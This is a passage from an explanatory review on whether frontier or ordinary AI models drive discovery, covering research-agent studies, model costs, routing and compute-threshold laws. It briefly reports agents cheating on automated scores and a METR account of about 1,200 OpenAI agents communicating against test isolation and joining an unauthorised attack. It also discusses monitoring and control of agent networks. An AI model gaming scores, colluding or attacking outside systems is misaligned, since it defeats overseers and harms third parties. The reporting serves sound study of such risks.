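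Poor taste explains only part of the models' low scores. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs it affected most. The task was hard for the experts too, who agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping pairs where an expert was confident and saw a large difference, so the test covers only fairly clear cases.

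*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on advances from across science published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models had to choose the method behind an advance from four options and predict whether a described advance would happen by a given date.

| Model | Chose the right method | Predicted whether it would happen |
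|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 45% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

Stronger models were much better at recognising a promising method, but no better at judging whether it would succeed in time. When they had to propose a method without being given options, even GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what scientists did. The proposals scored higher for feasibility, so many might have worked. A stronger model could well be worth its price to a laboratory comparing a few good options. None of the six models would have been much use for deciding which projects to fund among those that were unlikely to succeed.

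### Automated researchers at work

Two studies from summer 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 whole research problems and got opposite results. In one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question, and each paper's authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two cases are very few, but a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

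In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave their agents goals that a computer could score. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models without making the models less capable. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and posted the result where the others could build on it.

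The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, and also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that many attempts help. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so two days' work by five of them cost less than $1,000, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

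Human guidance didn't measurably help either. In 30 further runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. Taste in choosing ideas may matter little when a trial takes half an hour and a score shows at once whether it worked. But the score has to be a good measure, because when the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Monitors also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

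The agents in both studies ran on the same model, so the model's ability can't explain the difference. The tasks differed in several ways, most clearly in that one set had a fast automatic verifier while the other needed experts to judge the answer.

AI companies report larger gains from their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these self-reported figures. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

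Such numbers measure activity and impressions better than progress. A company can merge eight times as much code if AI writes many low-value programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. In a separate METR survey, technical workers estimated gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

Anthropic's most relevant figure measures judgement by comparing Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project is a different skill from choosing the project, so this result need not conflict with the near-chance scores in *TASTE*. AI may be acquiring the first skill earlier, perhaps because results soon show whether a step was right.

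### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

- the growth in software efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort for each extra point on the ECI
- the number of ECI points gained for each unit of growth in software efficiency

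They set the first at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the last at 6.5. With these values, progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more ECI point raised research effort by at least about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no benefit at the start and the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff by the end. Spread over 16 points, this comes to about 9% per point, below the threshold. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey would give only about 4%. Research effort would have needed to grow roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

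They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. Whether it falls short depends on how fast software efficiency is growing. If it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the generous estimate of 9%.

Their conversion between copies and capability supports the opposite conclusion. If it is right, the effect of one ECI point on research effort is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share would have to exceed half to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI researchers would fall just short. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

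Even if progress passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. AI is likely to help most with software that a computer can test quickly, such as code that makes chips run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. If these two kinds of work each account for half the cost of training a model, Amdahl's law limits the gain from the first to a factor of two until AI can also improve the second.

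## Where does deployment pay most, and when is a frontier model worth its price?

The companies that build AI researchers also sell the same models for work outside research, which may be worth more. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, disagreeing with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all put scientific progress at or near the top of AI's benefits. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the systems with the largest economic effect will be those that do common jobs reliably, most of which don't require exceptional ability.

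### The case for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett's argument starts with growth statistics. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add roughly the same amount for public research, bringing research's total share to about 20% of the growth. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

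Spending follows a similar pattern. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and it spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company also captures only part of the benefit of its own research, so it has less reason to use AI for research.

Erdil and Barnett also think that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including only one of the five most important. Tasks that require more include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would have to run equipment, manage long projects and work with colleagues, so it could also do most other jobs. They therefore expect automation to spread through ordinary work before it takes over research.

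They accept that a technology that fully automated research and did nothing else would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim the same technology would be worth more outside research.

### What past shares leave out

The historical shares come from a time when researchers were scarce. Erdil and Barnett's own figures suggest that extra labour could be worth more in research than spread across the economy. They estimate that 1% more labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more research. But the same amount of labour would increase the research workforce by 20%. On their figures, that would eventually raise output by a little over 2%, if laboratories and equipment grew to match. If all productivity growth came from research, as some economists assume, the gain would be over 5%.

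So a limited supply of AI labour might do more good in research, even if automating all ordinary work would be worth more in total. Companies might not use it that way, though, because much of the gain would go to other people.

Research may also be automated earlier than Erdil and Barnett expect. An AI that can't do the whole job can still do a laboratory's reading, coding and analysis while technicians prepare the samples. Researchers' salaries are high enough to justify an expensive model, and one good idea can make up for many bad ones, which is not true of surgery. These points are strongest for AI research, which needs little physical work and is the job AI companies understand best, and much weaker for laboratory biology.

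Erdil and Barnett also observed that automating parts of research, such as programming, had not dramatically sped up science. They wrote before autonomous coding agents became widely available, so their observation deserves less weight now.

The most serious omission is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, which output statistics don't count. A cheap drug that cures a child of leukaemia adds very little to GDP, though the parents would have given everything they owned for it. Erdil and Barnett extend their claim to medical progress, where they expect automation to help mainly by building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. They may be right, but growth statistics can't establish it. Their argument is much better as a forecast of where AI companies will earn money than as a measure of what research is worth.

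### Why broad automation may raise growth slowly

Automating ordinary work has its own bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research budgets.) The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

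(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 1% if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, makes up a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

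In these figures, the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly 80% with σ = 0.3. The actual increase is probably somewhere in between, since a programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports Erdil and Barnett's view that breadth matters. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

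Their forecasts have changed between drafts.

| Version | Scenario | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, January 2026 | baseline | income per person 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060 |
| 0.4, March 2026 | automation follows its historical pattern | income per person 13% above trend by 2060 |
| 0.4, March 2026 | the whole economy automates like the computer industry | growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040, and explosive growth by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people |

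Jones and Tonetti marked the January figures "very preliminary", and the March ones remain provisional. In July, Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) said growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, a figure that presumably comes from a later draft. The 13% in the table is a level of income, not a growth rate. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

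Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only when machines do the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. A stronger model might therefore be worth a great deal for the remaining tasks that cheap systems can't do.

### The cost of a correct result

A laboratory or company choosing a model faces a simpler calculation. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability, a model that succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, and somebody has to check every one of them. So

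cost per correct result = (running cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose a frontier model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a cheaper model costs $0.50 and succeeds 10% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Frontier model, per correct result | Cheaper model, per correct result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16.67 | $5 |
| $1.40 | $19 | $19 |
| $5 | $25 | $55 |
| $100 | $183 | $1,005 |

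When checking is free, the cheaper model costs much less overall. At $5 per check, it costs more than twice as much as the frontier model, and the two cost the same at $1.40 per check. For a person who earns $60 an hour, $1.40 pays for 84 seconds of checking, so the cheaper model is the better buy here only if a computer does the checking or a person can judge each result in less time than that.

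Price cuts don't move the break-even point much. If the cheaper model were free, it would rise only from $1.40 to $2. If the model's success rate doubled to 20% at its current price, it would rise to $4.25. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly, but when people check the work, making a cheap model more reliable helps more than cutting its price further.

The calculation assumes that checking is reliable and that every task is equally hard. If checking lets some wrong answers through, the cheaper model's results suffer more because it fails more often. Its lower price is no help on tasks it can never solve.

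### More code, but not much more software

Software companies offer the best evidence of what happens when AI makes attempts easy and people still do much of the checking. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

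| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, slightly below the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At that elasticity, extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and finish it.

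Even the extra releases may not have been worth much to users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor, or people hadn't found them yet.

Delay could explain some of the gap. Code can take weeks or months to ship, and agents that work alone only became widely available in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026). The study also leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

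He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one such company, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. After ten months, output per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. The study's main estimate of AI's effect, which removes changes that affected everyone at the company, is a factor of 1.46, and stricter methods give lower estimates.

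The developers don't seem to have inflated their count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. But the company had three times as many pull requests to review and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

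The company kept its checking costs down partly by having people check less. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure wouldn't show whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues didn't measure what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

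The attempts also became more expensive. Spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. A reviewer who earns $80 an hour costs $19 in about 14 minutes, so a careful review can easily cost more than the AI. A model that gets more changes right the first time saves money on both the AI and the review.

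Research can run into the same shortage of reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of the draft papers their swarms produced.

### Sending each task to the right model

A laboratory can use more than one model. It can send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model, which is called routing. Or it can try the cheap model on every task and use the strong one only when the cheap one fails, which is called a cascade.

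Trying the cheap model first makes sense when its success rate on that kind of task is greater than

cost of one cheap attempt, with checking / cost of a correct result from the strong model

In the earlier example with $5 checks, this is $5.50 divided by $25, so the cheap model must succeed at least 22% of the time. With free checking, 3% is enough. A model that averages 10% may do far better on some kinds of task, and routing sends it those tasks.

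*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a 2026 paper, lists several early routers that saved money on fairly simple questions. RouteLLM, from 2024, cut costs about 3.7-fold on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. At the same setting, it kept only 87% of GPT-4's score on school mathematics.

Savings on long tasks can be smaller. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open-weight models on real software bugs. The best recent small models did well on easy bugs but struggled with hard ones. Zhou and colleagues used recorded runs of two models to simulate a cascade on 466 bugs. It started with GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and switched to GLM-4.7 (355 billion) if the small model failed or ran out of time. The cascade fixed as many bugs as the large model alone and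 used 16.4% less computing time. On easy bugs, the saving reached 33%.

A router told in advance how long each bug would take a human engineer saved 17.9%, barely more than the cascade. A time limit was nearly as useful as that information because the small model usually finished quickly when it could solve the problem. In practice, a company would also need a way to spot wrong answers that arrive on time. The cascade also makes people wait longer because the large model starts from scratch.

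Zhou and colleagues chose to start with a weaker model that finished sooner, because the small model that fixed the most bugs took many more steps per bug, which made each attempt more expensive.

In *Scrouting*, Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving. They trained a small model to explore a program before another model tried to fix a bug in it. The small model wrote roughly a page of notes on which files mattered and how to reproduce the bug, and an automatic test removed any false claims about reproducing it. A router then chose one of four stronger models to fix the bug. The system fixed 159 of 266 bugs at $0.23 per fix, including the cost of the notes. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, fixed 158 at $1.27 per fix.

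The router contributed little. When Mukunda NS and colleagues gave every bug to the cheapest of the four models, along with the notes, the results were about as good. In a separate test on about a hundred bugs, the notes seemed to help the three cheaper models and slightly hurt the strongest, though the sample was too small to be sure. Careful preparation apparently made up for much of the difference between models, and the small model's computing time cost $1.13 in total. This is encouraging for anyone who can describe a problem precisely before paying for a solution, but it is weaker evidence about research where most of the difficulty is working out what to look for.

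Combining models did much less to extend what they could solve. In published results from three sets of software bugs, Mukunda NS and colleagues found that the strongest model also fixed 94%, 91% and 77% of the bugs that weaker models fixed. The bugs fixed by leading models from different companies overlapped by 90% or more. None of the routers the team tested reliably fixed more bugs than using the strongest model every time.

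Routing is therefore mainly a way to save money. If the strongest model has failed to solve a problem, a weaker one will seldom do better, but the money saved on routine tasks can pay for more attempts with the strong model or for an experiment that gives it new data.

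## Should governance target the strongest models or the mass of ordinary ones?

Which AI systems a government should watch depends on which ones can make dangerous discoveries. If a discovery such as a new way to break into power grids needs a frontier model, only a handful of companies can make it at first, so officials can test those companies' models and restrict the riskiest abilities. If many weaker systems could make the same discovery, testing a few companies would miss much of the danger. Officials would need to focus more on who has large amounts of inference compute, which open-weight models are available, how many agents are running, and how well society can withstand an attack.

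The choice affects useful discoveries too, because a rule that keeps a model away from attackers usually keeps it away from some scientists.

### Leaders first, everyone else later

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability can belong to the frontier one year and to almost everyone a few years later. They describe a developer who invests *i* dollars in training compute and gets a model with performance

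p = f_a(f_h(i))

f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of reaching a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

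Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, about $8 million two years later, and $600,000 after four years. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But a company that still spent $100 million after two years would get a model that would have cost almost $1.3 billion at the start. This is the performance effect, and it keeps the biggest spenders ahead, so they will usually be the first to discover a new capability, useful or dangerous.

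However, some dangerous abilities may appear first in small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Leading developers also lose their advantage in tasks with a performance ceiling, where a better model no longer gets better results, though they can still run more copies than anyone else.

The calculation assumes that each developer trains its own model. If a company publishes a model's parameters, others can use it without paying to train it. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so the speed at which most capabilities spread probably depends more on their release than on the decline in training costs, which takes years.

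### Using the time in between

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. She argues that governments should use this time to prepare for the capability, because they can't prevent its spread indefinitely.

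Her argument depends on distinguishing frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced, for example to learn how fast AI is progressing, while one with a fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The most advanced models remain expensive to train, so governments can keep track of the few companies that make them. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so controlling it means watching more and more people.

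Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She suggests using the buffer to help operators of power and water systems improve their security, build the abilities of new models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after an attack. Her examples for biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says these are only sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

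Many of these projects would take years, while open-weight models catch up within months. Governments therefore have to start work based on forecasts, before a frontier model has the full capability. Toner thought it was already time to start for models that help novices make known pathogens. She also supports delaying the open release of new capabilities, which gives governments more time to finish the work before those capabilities are widely available.

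Frontier models can help with defence, but they don't guarantee it. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. In cybersecurity, a stronger model can look for flaws before attackers find them, but somebody still has to install the fixes.

Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once, and she does not claim that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. Her case is strongest for human misuse of abilities that spread gradually. Her argument also gives governments a reason to test frontier models even if they mainly fear weaker ones, because what frontier models can do today is the best available forecast of what ordinary models will soon do.

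### What current rules count

The main laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, and the American ones also consider the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Size of developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with "systemic risk") | presumed to qualify above 10²⁵ operations | no revenue test | full enforcement powers scheduled from August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | above 10²⁶ operations | extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
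| Illinois SB 315 | above 10²⁶ operations | extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The EU's figure is a presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest it by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (Paul, Weiss). EU law therefore targets frontier models and uses training compute as a convenient way to identify them.

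That proxy is becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies.

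Whether a higher threshold makes sense depends on what it is meant to cover. To keep covering only the frontier, the threshold must rise as leading companies spend more. The same threshold can't also keep covering a fixed dangerous capability, because that requires lowering it as better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Pilz, Heim and Brown give for image recognition, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ after about two and a half years.

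The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same definitions and adds an annual independent audit. Both laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training.

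These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the two states can use, wherever the developer is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

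They still miss much of what would matter if weaker systems were enough:

- A company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer under New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It could run 100,000 agents on a rented model without any duties under this law.
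- A developer with $400 million in revenue could publish the parameters of a model above the threshold and have only the lighter duties.
- A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of separate small attacks wouldn't count, even if together they did more harm.

An earlier bill in the New York State Senate came closer to covering cheap systems because it included models made by knowledge distillation. This technique trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended law leaves out the provision on distilled models. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly included a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

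The state laws also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Companies restrict some AI abilities without a law requiring it. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access in stages through its Daybreak programme.

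Staged access of this kind gives defenders a head start without withholding the whole model. It works only while comparable abilities are unavailable elsewhere, and OpenAI itself decides who gets access.

### Can heavy use make up for light training?

None of these thresholds counts the computation that goes into running a model. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could defeat the whole approach. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation:

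effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well below every threshold in the table. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. It would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model with ten times its training compute.

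Using 10,000 times as much inference would take a great deal of computation if done for every task, but not if done for only a few important ones. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-class model are 10 trillion tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. At that scale of inference, an answer would take 10 million tokens. On his simplified arithmetic, a million such answers would use as much computation as the training did, and an attacker might need only one.

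The formula only summarizes average trade-offs. Ord acknowledges that extra inference helps some tasks much more than others, and that many methods reach a limit, as repeated attempts do, though he expected developers to keep raising that limit. A threshold on training compute therefore remains useful for tasks where weak models stall, and these may include the most dangerous ones.

Ord also expected heavy inference to make open-weight models less important, because users would have to pay for the computation themselves. Low prices have so far weakened that argument. At the rate in the AISI example, 10 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about 12 cents.

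Inference scaling would make governance easier in some ways. If a new model needs 100 times as much computation for each task, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match people at a job might also cost more than hiring people, which would give researchers time to study the systems before they became common.

Ord suggests one remedy, which is to cover models above 10²⁶ operations and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if they have been trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries. A rule that added training and inference compute together would have a deeper problem, because the same model would be legal in one use and regulated in another.

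*Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing support for a compromise that uses training compute as a first screen and applies other rules when models run. It sorts the possible mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. It mainly criticizes engineers for designing such mechanisms without a legal framework, and policy researchers for proposing legal duties without working out how to enforce them.

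Large cloud providers are the obvious place to start. Pilz and colleagues suggest that they identify their biggest customers, watch for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down models that are causing harm. These measures would cover somebody who rented thousands of chips for one huge run, but would do less about somebody who used their own hardware or spread the work across many providers, which is much easier with inference than with training.

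Developers can also use inference compute to create the next model. They can let a model reason at length, train a new model to produce the same answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go this way. Ord warns that a company could make rapid progress like this without telling anyone, because the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a model is deployed.

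Recent rules partly address this concern. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The state laws go further by requiring large developers to report on internal use. This requirement matters most if frontier models drive discovery, since a company's strongest model may do its most important research before the public knows the model exists.

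### When no single model has the dangerous ability

Even perfect tests of individual models could miss an ability that exists only in a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. In their example, four agents with different tools and skills together produce a financial report that none could produce alone.

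Their reasons are largely economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so companies will buy cheaper specialised agents and software to direct work among them. Shared communication protocols already help agents find and use one another's skills. General ability might build up slowly as more agents join, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. People could also do small or physical tasks within the system while the agents set the goals.

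In the financial example, each agent lacks a tool or skill that a single frontier model could probably have, so the example doesn't show that limited agents can do something a strong one can't. Combining models also rarely fixed software bugs that the strongest one had failed to fix. Tomašev and colleagues wrote when most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models have since far exceeded that, so a group is now less likely to reach general ability before any single model does.

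A group doesn't need general intelligence to do harm, though. Many cheap agents could overwhelm a defence or collude on prices using skills each already has. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security test that should have kept them apart, and that many had joined an unauthorised attack on another company. The agents belonged to a leading developer, so the incident is a good reason to monitor groups but not evidence that weak agents can do such harm.

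Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade services, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. Agents would work in an environment cut off from the open internet and from critical infrastructure, and people would approve their actions before they affected the outside world. To detect a patchwork AGI, monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and look for clusters that keep working closely together.

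Nobody appears to have built such a detector for a large open network. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents a system for governing economies of agents. The system monitors individual agents and pairs, but the paper acknowledges that this would not reveal a capable group forming within the network. It also notes that if safety certification makes an agent slower and more expensive, uncertified agents will win its customers.

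Isolation has a price as well. A research agent that can't reach the internet or order an experiment without approval is less useful.

### Access against concentration of power

Restricting frontier models does the most good and the most harm when only those models can make breakthroughs. The restrictions then give strong protection against dangerous discoveries, but they also give a few companies and governments control over valuable ones. If weaker systems are enough, outside researchers lose less from the restrictions, which also provide less protection.

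Critics of licensing worry about how officials would use their power. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some government review is probably necessary, but an arbitrary process with unknown standards could reward good relations with the government as much as safety. The commentary also points out that rules about deployment miss models that companies use only internally.

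Restrictions could also slow research by excluding people with unusual interests. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to explore a wider range of uses than companies do. Publishing a model's parameters also lets independent researchers examine it for faults. After some leading scientists died, outsiders tried ideas that the established field had neglected. If outsiders are especially likely to do this in general, keeping the best tools from them could prevent discoveries without anyone noticing.

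But open access doesn't guarantee equality. Ord observes that when better answers require more inference, rich users can buy better answers. A free model is of limited use to a university that can't afford to run it 10,000 times on a hard problem.

The best argument against publishing a model's parameters immediately is that a company can't take them back from everyone who has downloaded them. A company that waits can still publish them next year if they seem safe. Waiting is therefore valuable when a few months would reveal more about the risks. A longer delay is harder to justify, because researchers lose the benefits and somebody else may release an equivalent model anyway.

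Restrictions are also harder to enforce on weak systems than on strong ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the cluster of chips needed to train it. Toner thinks export controls can plausibly limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but not who puts eight chips in a basement. Enforcing a permanent ban on moderately capable systems would require far more surveillance of ordinary people than restricting frontier systems would.

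### Measures that don't depend on the answer

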